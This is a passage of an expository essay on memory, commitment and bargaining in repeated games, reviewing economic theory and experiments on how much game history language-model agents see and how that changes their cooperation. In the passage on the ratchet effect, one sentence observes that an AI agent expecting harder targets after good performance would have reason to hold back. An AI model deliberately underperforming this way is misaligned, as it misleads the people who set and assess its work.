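5. That hope depends on the extortioner noticing the refusal and being able to respond. If the extortioner has fixed its rule and "gone to lunch", refusing is futile.

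With an extortion factor of 3, the opponent scores 1.91 points a round by cooperating fully and 1 by always defecting, while an equal split would give it 3. Suppose it defects for the first 100 rounds of a 1,000-round match and then cooperates, whether or not the extortioner has switched to an equal split. The opponent loses 91 points by defecting. If the extortioner does switch, the opponent gains 982 points over the remaining 900 rounds. So defecting first is worthwhile if the chance that the extortioner switches is above about 9 percent.

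Press and Dyson advise an extortioner to stay and watch for signs of refusal if its opponent has a theory of mind, and perhaps to lower its demand. But their argument also suggests a tougher approach. If the extortioner could *prove* that it had gone to lunch, the chance of a concession would be zero, and an opponent who cared only about its own payoff would give in at once. An opponent who learns by trial and error gives in too, though more slowly. The one who holds out is the one who understands that the rule could change but does not know that it won't. (Many people refuse anyway, as the experiments with extortionate programs showed.)

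Simulated negotiators also benefit from refusing to move. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2015), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had pairs of agents trade coloured chips, which they needed to cross a board. Neither agent knew where the other wanted to go, and each round of offers reduced their scores by a point. A depth-0 agent learned only from how its partner responded to offers. Against a depth-1 partner, it did best by repeating the same offer, whatever the response.

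The depth-1 partner considered what the stubborn agent wanted and found a deal that agent would accept. The partner did better than it would have with no deal, but the stubborn agent got the larger share. A second level of depth helped against a depth-1 agent but not against a depth-0 agent. This is because a depth-2 agent makes some offers only to change what its partner believes, and these have no benefit if the partner doesn't draw conclusions from them. Two depth-2 agents usually divided the gains about equally.

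### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller could get $15,000 for it elsewhere. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who understands this accepts $16,000.

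*Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet, 1989) applies this logic to a player with limited memory. In its model, one player uses a finite automaton that can always get back from any of its internal states to any other, and the other player has no limits. No mistake does permanent damage, so the unlimited player can experiment until it has learned the automaton's rule and then play a best response forever. In the long run, no other strategy earns it more against any such automaton. But this makes the unlimited player predictable, and the limited player can exploit that by choosing an automaton to which the best response is one that benefits the limited player.

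In the prisoner's dilemma, four internal states are enough. Consider a machine that alternates between cooperating and defecting for as long as its opponent cooperates. If the opponent ever defects, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated three times in a row, and then starts again. These are the long-run payoffs for the opponent's main options:

| Opponent's reply | Opponent earns | Machine earns |
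|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 4 |
| Defect whenever the machine is about to cooperate | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

An opponent with perfect recall can work out the whole rule, and having done so it should always cooperate and accept 1.5.

Commitment works only if the players can gain something together. In matching pennies, being predictable is a weakness, because a machine loses every round once its opponent has learned its rule.

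### Short memories and common interests

Limited memory can also help both sides. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) studies repeated games with *common interests*, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. In the stag hunt, for example, both hunters do best by hunting stag together, which gives them 4 each. They can still get stuck hunting hare, because neither gains by going after stag alone.

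Now suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton that responds only to its partner's last few moves. The possible automata must include those that repeat a single move whatever happens. Aumann and Sorin prove that, if this chance is small enough and the match long enough, equilibria without randomisation exist, and all of them give both players close to the best outcome.

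The idea behind the proof is that if the players were stuck in a worse pattern, one of them could gain by hunting stag in every round, as a very simple automaton would. The other would come to believe that it faced an automaton and would experiment to find out which one. It would discover that hunting stag is the best reply, and both would then earn 4. The worse pattern is therefore not an equilibrium.

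The second player is willing to experiment only because an automaton with short recall soon forgets. If the automaton might punish one wrong move forever, experimenting could be too dangerous. Aumann and Sorin write that "remembering the distant past is not a good means for fostering cooperation."

The players in the theorem remember everything, and only the automata they think they might be facing have short memories. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a forgetful player can gain an advantage over one with a long memory. It also concerns games with common interests, where the players agree on which outcome is best, so there is no larger share to win. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5 and so prefers that outcome to mutual cooperation.

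The proof does use a trick, imitating a machine, that also works where interests conflict. Aumann and Sorin describe an earlier result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) for the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. If there is a small chance that one player is a tit-for-tat machine, and the match is long enough, the players cooperate in nearly every round, because that player gains by behaving as the machine would.

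### When commitment fails

A commitment works on a modelling opponent only if the opponent knows about it and believes it. If Schelling's buyer kept his bet secret, the seller might hold out for $18,000, and the sale would fall through. Gilboa and Samet's unlimited player can discover the machine's rule by experimenting, but only if the match is long and the player knows it faces a machine. An opponent can learn from past moves which rule a player has followed, but not that the player is unable to change it. An opponent who suspects a bluff has the same reason to hold out as one facing an extortioner who can still change strategy.

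If both sides commit, both can also end up worse off. If the seller had made a similar bet against selling for less than $19,000, there would have been no sale, and the two would have lost the $5,000 of value it would have produced. When two of de Weerd and colleagues' stubborn negotiators met and neither would accept the other's first offer, both were penalised for 100 rounds of talks and gained nothing. The four-state machine and tit-for-tat fall into mutual defection by the fifth round and earn 1 each per round from then on, when a player who adapted to tit-for-tat could have earned 3. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and wants the other to see the commitment in time to adapt.

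The stronger player can commit too, and may be better at choosing a rule to suit its opponent. But the weaker player may be more credible, because a machine that cannot reconsider doesn't need to convince anyone that it will keep to its rule. A player that can reconsider needs a contract, a reputation or some other way to bind itself. An agent with a long memory and deep reasoning can gain as much from commitment as a simpler one if it can prove that it will ignore what it later learns.

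## Experiments on history length in language-model agents

The players in the theory either choose their strategies well or learn by a known rule. A language-model agent does neither; it reads the rules of the game and a list of past rounds, then writes a move. A longer list may help it recognise an opponent's strategy, but may also change how it plays for reasons that have little to do with the opponent.

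Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this with seven open models, whose weights anyone can download. They varied the history length from 0 to 80 rounds, ran matches of up to 500 rounds, and repeated each setting three times. All the agents in a match used the same model and, in the main experiment, saw the same number of past rounds. The prompt asked each agent to maximise its total payoff in the long run and told it that another round would follow with a probability of 99 percent. The agents had to write out their reasoning before each move. They played four games:

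- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players either keeps a point or puts it into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contribution costs the contributor 1 and returns 0.5 to every player.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
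- **Trust game.** Both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one cooperates, the payoffs depend on which role that player has.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less as the history grew longer. In the other ten, they cooperated almost all the time once they could see at least two rounds, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90 percent at one history length in the trust game. These are some of the cooperation rates, in percent:

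| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 81.7 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
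| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |

In all 28 settings, agents cooperated more with two rounds of history than with none. This fits the theory, since a player needs some memory to reciprocate. The theory gives no reason for cooperation to fall with longer histories.

The "memory curse" did not affect every model in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B cooperated less with longer histories, and the other five models stayed at or near 100 percent. Some of the drops in cooperation also reduced payoffs only a little. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 89 to 8 percent, but its average payoff only fell from 4.85 to 3.97, which suggests that the agents mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4. The results also varied a lot between runs. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100 percent of the time with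 ten rounds of history and 67 percent with twenty, where the standard deviation across the three runs was 43 points.

### Why cooperation falls

Liu and colleagues think that long histories keep old conflicts in the prompt. When one stray defection leads to retaliation, agents that see only the last two rounds no longer see the conflict two rounds after it ends, while agents that see the last 80 may keep reacting to it.

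To check that the content of the history mattered and not just its length, they kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates, in percent, with those from the main experiment:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
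| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

The length of the prompt therefore can't explain the fall in cooperation. A long record of cooperation produced more cooperation than a short real record did, but the long record had to be almost entirely cooperative. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, Gemma and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only about 11 percent of the time.

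Part of the change in the agents' behavior could be a sensible response to false evidence, because a partner who seems to have cooperated 78 times in a row is more likely to cooperate next time than one who has mostly defected. The test therefore doesn't show that the agents overreact to bad histories.

In a second test, the agents gave only their move, without writing out any reasoning. The most striking increase was in the trust game with 80 rounds of history, where Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 100 percent. Liu and colleagues emphasise the largest such change for each model. Across all 28 settings at that history length, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. In one of those four, the public goods game with Gemma, the agents contributed 53 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it. Even without written reasoning,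 GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91 percent with two rounds of history to 2 percent with 80.

The third test changed how a model reasons. Liu and colleagues first counted words in the agents' written reasoning and found that, in the settings where cooperation held up, agents used more forward-looking language, such as "long-term" and "reputation", relative to words about risk and past patterns. They then trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50 to 99.9 percent in that game, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma.

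This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98 percent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation. They acknowledge that the training may therefore have taught the model simply to cooperate. If so, the fine-tuned model would be easy to exploit.

Forward-looking language can also rest on a mistake. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model's rationale for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, which was based on an expected match length of four rounds. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was 1.33 rounds.

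### Pairing a short memory with a long one

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw 2 past rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer history always cooperated less than its partner, by 10 to 28 percentage points:

| Model | Short-memory agent cooperates | Long-memory agent cooperates | Two short-memory agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0% | 17.7% | 51.2% |
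| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 5.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2% | 12.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3% | 4.2% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.5% | 37.8% |

Part of this gap could come from the roles. The short-memory agent was always Player 1, and the trust game's payoffs give the two roles different incentives. A fairer test would also have included games in which Player 1 had the longer memory.

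These rates also don't show which agent earned more. A player's payoff in this game depends on how often both players cooperated in the same round, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

In the public goods game, the rates are enough. A player keeps its point whenever it does not contribute, and receives half a point for every contribution by anyone. Its average payoff is therefore

1 − (its own contribution rate) + ½ × (the sum of all three rates)

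In a group of one short-memory and two long-memory agents, all running on GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent contributed in 37.7 percent of rounds and the other two in 5.0 percent each. The three rates sum to 0.477, so every agent received about 0.24 a round from the pool. The short-memory agent earned 1 − 0.377 + 0.24, or about 0.86 a round, and each long-memory agent earned about 1.19. The short-memory agent would have earned at least 1 a round by never contributing.

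In a group of three short-memory agents, each contributed 47.4 percent of the time and so earned about 1.24. The long-memory agents thus had a large relative advantage over their short-memory partner, but earned less than members of a group in which nobody had a long memory. The same calculation for all five models gives these payoffs per round:

| Model | Short-memory agent with two long-memory partners | Each of those long-memory partners | Each agent when all three have short memory | Each agent when all three have long memory |
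|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

GPT-OSS-20B shows this pattern most strongly, and Mistral shows it less strongly. Gemma's long-memory agents did about as well as members of a group with only short-memory agents. Llama-4-Scout's mixed groups cooperated more than its short-memory groups did, so everyone in the mixed groups earned slightly more. Llama-3.3-70B always contributed, whatever its memory length.

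### Would one agent gain by switching?

GPT-OSS-20B's long-memory agents earned 1.19, compared with 1.24 for agents in the all-short group. This difference doesn't show whether a longer memory would help a single agent, because two agents' memories differ between those groups. A developer who can change only one agent needs to know what it would earn as the only long-memory agent in the group.

Liu and colleagues ran such groups but report only the overall contribution rate, which was 28.2 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. At that rate, each agent receives about 0.42 from the pool, so the long-memory agent earned 1.42 minus its own contribution rate. It did better than in the all-short group if it contributed in fewer than about 19 percent of rounds. If it contributed in 5 percent of rounds, like the long-memory agents in the other mixed group, it earned about 1.37, clearly more than in the all-short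 group. But it had more cooperative partners here and may have contributed more often in return.

The published rates are enough to work out whether a longer memory helps an agent whose two partners already have long memories. With GPT-OSS-20B, such an agent earned 0.86 a round with a short memory and would have earned about 1.11 with a long one, or 1.03 if calculated from the contribution rate in the main experiment. With Mistral, a long memory raises the payoff from 1.14 to 1.25. With Gemma, it makes almost no difference. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent does better with a short memory, earning 1.44 against 1.23, though that model's all-long groups varied widely between runs.

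If one agent also gains by being the first to switch to a longer memory, choosing a memory length for GPT-OSS-20B resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would lengthen its own agent's memory, and all three agents would end up worse off than at the start. In Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues' memory dilemma, by contrast, choosing the shorter memory amounted to defecting.

Even a clear gain would not show that the extra 78 rounds contained useful information. A model with fixed weights that sees only two past rounds follows a fixed rule with two rounds of recall, except that its prompt also includes the round number. By the theorem on short-memory opponents, some rule with two rounds of recall could therefore earn as much against two such partners as any long-memory agent.

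GPT-OSS-20B's relative advantage seems to come from contributing less. It contributed in 4.2 percent of rounds when it saw no history and so could not adjust to its partners. An agent with no memory would therefore have contributed about as rarely as the agents with 80 rounds of history.

### How far the results reach

All seven models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Size alone doesn't predict which models cooperate less with longer histories, since GPT-OSS-120B did so in three of the four games and the smaller Llama-3.3-70B in only one. The agents in each match also ran on the same model. Two copies that both become defensive can make each other worse off, but a long-memory agent might fare differently against a model that forgives or retaliates harder.

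Liu and colleagues didn't train any agent to exploit its partner or tell any agent that its partner had a shorter memory. Their experiments therefore show what these models do with a longer record by default, not how much an agent could gain from one. In the ShapeLLM experiments, a richer record of the current match also gave a learner no reliable advantage.

Most earlier experiments with language models in repeated games lasted ten rounds or fewer. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), agents that could exchange messages played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many rounds there would be. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through the last round. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because 15 rounds are too few to produce a long history, and messages may help agents return to cooperation after a defection.

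*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a tournament against classical strategies and showed the models every earlier round. Their lead grew as matches went on, which would happen if they were learning their opponents' rules, but also if they had a constant advantage per round. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same models with shorter histories.

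One experiment found the opposite effect for the first round of memory. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated two-dimensional space, where they could move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent had randomly drawn personality scores and could see its last few encounters with each neighbour. Cooperation fell as this memory grew:

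| Encounters remembered with each neighbour | Cooperation | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents with no history mostly defected. Hishiki and colleagues' agents had more information even without memory, because they could see what each neighbour was currently playing. They could also move away from a defector instead of retaliating. Personality also affected the results, since cooperation broadly survived longer memories when the agents had no assigned personalities. As the record grew, the agents' written reasoning became more negative in Hishiki and colleagues' study, while in Liu and colleagues' study it used fewer cooperative words but showed little increase in defensive ones.

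The format of the history may also affect the results, so *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares histories written as sentences to histories in a table, each with and without summary statistics such as the opponent's cooperation rate.

### Knowing the pattern and acting on it

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) showed models the full history of ten-round games, and the models knew how long the games would last. The strongest model tested, GPT-4, is several generations old, but the experiments clearly show how an agent can have a full record of a game and still use it badly.

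In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 8 points each, two defectors get 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. GPT-4 started by cooperating. If its partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Over ten rounds, this earns GPT-4 90 points (0 in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine), compared with 72 if it had forgiven its partner at once.

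Continuing to defect after the partner's single defection therefore raised GPT-4's score, but only because this partner never retaliated. A player with no memory that defected in every round would have earned 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 points. GPT-4 defected in every round when Akata and colleagues told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. It thus scored 5 points more when it knew the partner's rule than when it only observed the partner's moves. When they instead told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection.

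In a second game, two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that activity gets 10 and the other gets 7. Otherwise both get nothing. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two activities. GPT-4 always chose its own favourite, which matches the partner's choice half the time and so earns an average of 5 a round. It could have averaged 8.5 by matching its partner's choice every round.

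When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't use the prediction when choosing its own move. When they made it state a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate from the fifth round. Prompting it this way also helped it coordinate with people in this game. The extra step helped GPT-4 make better use of what was already in its prompt, without giving it more memory.

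### People with short records

Liu and colleagues compare their findings to those of Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. In that experiment, 368 students played in groups of eight for 150 rounds, with a random partner each round. The students could not recognise their partners, so the experimenters controlled how much they could remember by showing them between zero and four of their most recent encounters with the current partner, depending on the session.

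When students saw no record of past encounters, cooperation fell to about 10 percent. It was highest, at about 60 percent, when they saw two past encounters, and significantly lower when they saw four. But with any record, cooperation eventually rose above 50 percent, so the decline from the peak was small compared with the collapses in some language models.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record of unbroken cooperation makes people less likely to break it, but defections weigh more heavily than cooperation as the record grows. In the model they fitted to the data, a conditional cooperator who sees only cooperation from another has a 91 percent chance of cooperating after two encounters and a 99 percent chance after four. If the partner cooperated in only half of those encounters, the chance falls slightly, from 80 percent after two to 76 percent after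 four.

Liu and colleagues describe the students as overwhelmed by historical noise. That description seems too strong for people who saw at most four encounters. The experiment also did not test leverage, because everyone in a session saw the same number of past encounters.

Other experiments burden people's memory with a second task instead of controlling what they see, and their results are mixed. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, found that people cooperated and punished less when they also had to classify tones. The same three researchers found no such effect in an earlier experiment, *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (2016). Baek and colleagues cite earlier work by Wedekind and Milinski that suggests people trade off using a sophisticated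 strategy in the prisoner's dilemma against doing well in an unrelated task.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Most of the language models in the study barely reacted to the change or reacted in the opposite direction. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent when partners changed, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and a longer record can't give leverage to an agent that cooperates with every partner.

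### Notes from earlier matches

The clearest gain from memory comes from an experiment in which one player kept notes between games. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a series of six-round games of rock-paper-scissors against the same opponent. The opponent was another language model told to follow a particular strategy, such as a fixed sequence or a reaction to the last move. Both models could see the earlier rounds of the current game, but only the first had notes from earlier games.

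After each game, a separate model updated a short file of notes on the opponent, with a limit of 512 tokens. Cai and colleagues trained this note-taking model, MemoPilot, by rewarding it for how well the player did in the next game. The player's own weights never changed. These are the average numbers of rounds won minus rounds lost per game, for two different players:

| What the player has from earlier games | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-235B |
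|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The full record | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Notes by an untrained 14-billion-parameter model | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Notes by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger untrained model | 1.64 | 1.46 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced human players | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Notes by MemoPilot | 3.28 | 3.27 |

This experiment directly tests absolute advantage. The full record did not help even the larger player, while MemoPilot's trained notes improved results by almost three rounds out of six. In a version of poker, Qwen2.5-14B lost 1.36 chips a game without memory and 1.22 with the full record, but won 2.03 with the notes.

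The contrast with the full record fits the theory, in which a player who knows the opponent's rule needs to remember very little else. But MemoPilot had learned what kinds of rule to look for by training against a large pool of similar strategies, an advantage most agents would lack. Its opponents also never changed their strategies in response, whereas a learner or a deeper reasoner would.

Without such training, notes can make matters worse. In the table, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's notes left both players worse off than no memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds a similar problem in tasks that are not games. Agents that had to rewrite a summary of their experiences after every task did worse than agents that could choose what to do with their experiences. The agents with a choice mostly kept the original episodes. Replacing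 a long record with a running summary may therefore lose the details that would identify an opponent's rule.

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes a weakness of retrieving whole episodes. Its agent draws on a store of games it has won, and the paper warns that such an agent can become too attached to the styles of past opponents and may then apply old lessons to new opponents they don't fit. The same danger is easy to see in the setting of *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), where agents running on GPT-5.1 play repeated games of Avalon, a game of hidden roles, and carry written observations about one another from game to game. If each game deals out new roles, an accurate note that "Bob was evil this game" is poor evidence about Bob's role in the next one.

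## Repeated bargaining between unequal agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know all the payoffs, so each can learn only how the other behaves. In bargaining, each side usually also has private information. A buyer knows the most it would pay, a seller knows the lowest price it would take, and neither has much reason to tell the other. Every accepted or refused offer reveals something about these limits. A buyer's limit may stay the same for years, unlike a hidden role in Avalon, so old deals can remain good evidence about it.

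### What a record of past deals reveals

Suppose a supplier sells a buyer one unit a week and has no costs. The buyer's limit is 80, but the supplier knows only that it lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The buyer accepts any price up to its limit and never thinks about later weeks. The supplier can then find the limit by repeatedly halving the range:

| Week | Price | Buyer's reply | Where the limit must lie |
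|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Accepts | 50 to 100 |
| 2 | 75 | Accepts | 75 to 100 |
| 3 | 87 | Refuses | 75 to 87 |
| 4 | 81 | Refuses | 75 to 81 |
| 5 | 78 | Accepts | 78 to 81 |

Most of the benefit comes early. The two refusals cost the supplier two sales at 75, or 150 in total, and raise its price by only 3. It therefore needs fifty sales at the new price to recover the loss.

A supplier with no memory has to charge every buyer the same price every week. Its best price is 50, which half of all buyers accept, so it earns an average of 25 per buyer each week. With a record and enough time, it can charge each buyer almost that buyer's limit. These limits average 50, so memory can nearly double the supplier's income.

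The buyer's rule uses no memory, but the supplier gains by remembering because it doesn't know the buyer's limit. If it did, it could charge 80 every week without remembering anything. To find the limit, the supplier only has to remember two numbers, the highest price the buyer has accepted and the lowest it has refused.

### The ratchet effect

A buyer who looks ahead can spoil this search by refusing offers it would otherwise accept. If accepting 50 this week means a price of 75 next week, the buyer may do better by refusing. A buyer who reveals that it would pay more faces a higher price from then on, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. In their survey of pricing by purchase history, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005) credit the idea to a 1985 paper by Freixas and colleagues.

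A case with two possible limits shows how this affects the seller. The buyer's limit is 100 with a probability of 70 percent and 60 otherwise. The match lasts ten equally weighted rounds, and the buyer accepts if it is indifferent.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's average total |
|---|---|---|
| Has no memory and always charges 100 | Either kind | 700 |
| Starts at 100, drops to 60 for good after a refusal | Thinks only of the current round | 862 |
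| Same plan | Looks ahead | 540 |
| Remembers, and expects the buyer to look ahead | Looks ahead | 610 |

In the second row, a buyer with the higher limit pays 100 ten times. A buyer with the lower limit refuses once and then pays 60 nine times, for a total of 540. The average is 862, so memory raises the seller's earnings by 162.

In the third row, the high-limit buyer sees that it would gain nothing in any round if it accepted 100. If it refuses once, it pays 60 in each of the other nine rounds and gains 40 each time, or 360 in all. It therefore refuses, and the seller gets 540 from either kind of buyer.

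A lower opening price would not get high-limit buyers to reveal themselves. Because the seller would charge them 100 in every later round, the opening offer would have to be worth 360 to them, so the seller would have to pay them 260 to take the item. Low-limit buyers would accept that offer too, so accepting it would reveal nothing. The seller does best to charge everyone 60 for nine rounds. In the tenth, buying at a high price can no longer raise a buyer's later prices, so the seller charges 100 and sells to the 70 percent who can pay it. Its average total is 540 + 70 = 610.

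*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyses long relationships of this kind. According to Fudenberg and Villas-Boas's explanation of the result, the seller always charges the lower limit if the discount factor is above 1/2 and the relationship is long enough. A high-limit buyer who refuses once gives up at most one round's gain and gets the same gain in every later round. With a discount factor above 1/2, the later rounds together are worth more than the current one.

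The loss is even larger when the limit could be anywhere between 0 and 100. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) note that a seller that could commit to future prices would earn an average of 25 a round. A seller that can't commit charges the lowest possible price in all but the last few rounds, and its total income stays about the same however many rounds there are.

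The effect also occurs outside pricing. Laffont and Tirole (1988) study a principal who can't observe an agent's ability and updates the agent's incentives after seeing its first results. In their model, no first-period scheme gets agents of every ability to reveal how able they are. An AI agent that expects harder targets after performing well would have the same reason to hold back.

### When remembering hurts the seller

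In the example, the seller that can remember earns 90 less than the one that can't. The seller with memory could ignore what it knows, but a buyer who looks ahead doesn't believe that it will.

Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe a similar loss in a two-round market with many buyers. If buyers' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, a seller who can't recognise its customers charges 50 in both rounds and earns 47.5 per buyer. A seller who can recognise them charges about 33 in the first round, then 59 to those who bought and 30 to those who didn't. Buyers with limits between 33 and 59 wait for the lower price in the second round, and the seller earns about 42.9 per buyer.

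Committing to prices in advance removes the seller's loss, but using the record still doesn't raise its profit. Acquisti and Varian (2001) prove this for two rounds and two possible limits in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*. With the limits in the example, always charging 100 earns an average total of 140 over two rounds, and always charging 60 earns 120. The best plan that uses purchase history earns 130, halfway between them. Its earnings are halfway between those of the two flat prices for any pair of limits, so one of the flat prices always earns at least as much.

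The record does earn the seller more if enough buyers think only of the current round. In the example, starting at 100 and dropping to 60 after a refusal earns more than a flat price of 100 if more than about 82 percent of buyers are short-sighted. Over ten rounds, about half is enough, because each short-sighted buyer with the higher limit keeps paying 100. A purchasing agent told only to get the best price today could easily be short-sighted. A no-regret buyer can be exploited in a related way.

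Buyers who look ahead can also keep a seller from linking them to their past purchases. In Acquisti and Varian's model, buyers can delete their cookies, the small files by which a website recognises them, or pay anonymously. A software agent that can open a new account for each purchase has the same defence.

A seller can also use its record of a customer to improve the product, for example with personal recommendations or saved payment details. Acquisti and Varian find that charging returning customers more can then be profitable, even if customers anticipate this, as long as buyers willing to pay higher prices value the improvement more than other buyers do.

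Sellers who want to keep their records can instead promise to limit how they use them. Devanur and colleagues study a promise never to raise the price after a purchase. If the most a buyer will pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, a seller who makes this promise earns about 710 over 100 rounds. That is far more than it would earn with no promise, but far less than the 2,500 it could earn by fixing all its prices in advance. The gap widens with more rounds, because income under the promise grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

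A long-term contract also helps the seller. Suppose again that the buyer's limit is either 100 or 60, and that the discount factor is 0.9. A contract that fixes the price at 64 a round leaves a high-limit buyer exactly as well off as refusing once and then paying 60 forever, and the buyer can accept it without fear of a later increase. Hart and Tirole show that such contracts make the seller better off even if the two sides can renegotiate them.

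### Reputation and short records

The buyer who refuses 100 gets its leverage from the seller's memory. The refusal builds a reputation for having a low limit only because the seller remembers it. A seller with no memory would ask for 100 again next week whatever the buyer had done.

Sellers can build reputations too. Suppose a seller meets a new buyer every week and wants 100, though it would accept 60. Each buyer holds out for 60 unless it can see that the seller has gone three weeks without giving a discount. Establishing this record means giving up three sales at 60, which costs the seller 180. It more than recovers this with five later sales at 100 instead of 60, which earn it an extra 200. But if buyers can see only the last two weeks, the seller loses its advantage as the stronger side, because it can't show them a three-week record and loses 60 every week it refuses to give a discount.

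Economists study this kind of interaction with a model in which a patient player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees part of the player's record. The opponents think the player might be a type that always takes the same action. Economists ask whether the player can secure its *commitment payoff*, the amount it could get by binding itself to that action. Liu and Skrzypacz, in *Limited Records and Reputation*, show that limiting the record to the last few periods greatly changes how the players behave in equilibrium. In a 2014 paper by the same two economists, the patient player is sure of its commitment payoff once the record is longer than a cutoff, which depends on how likely its opponents initially thought the committed type was.

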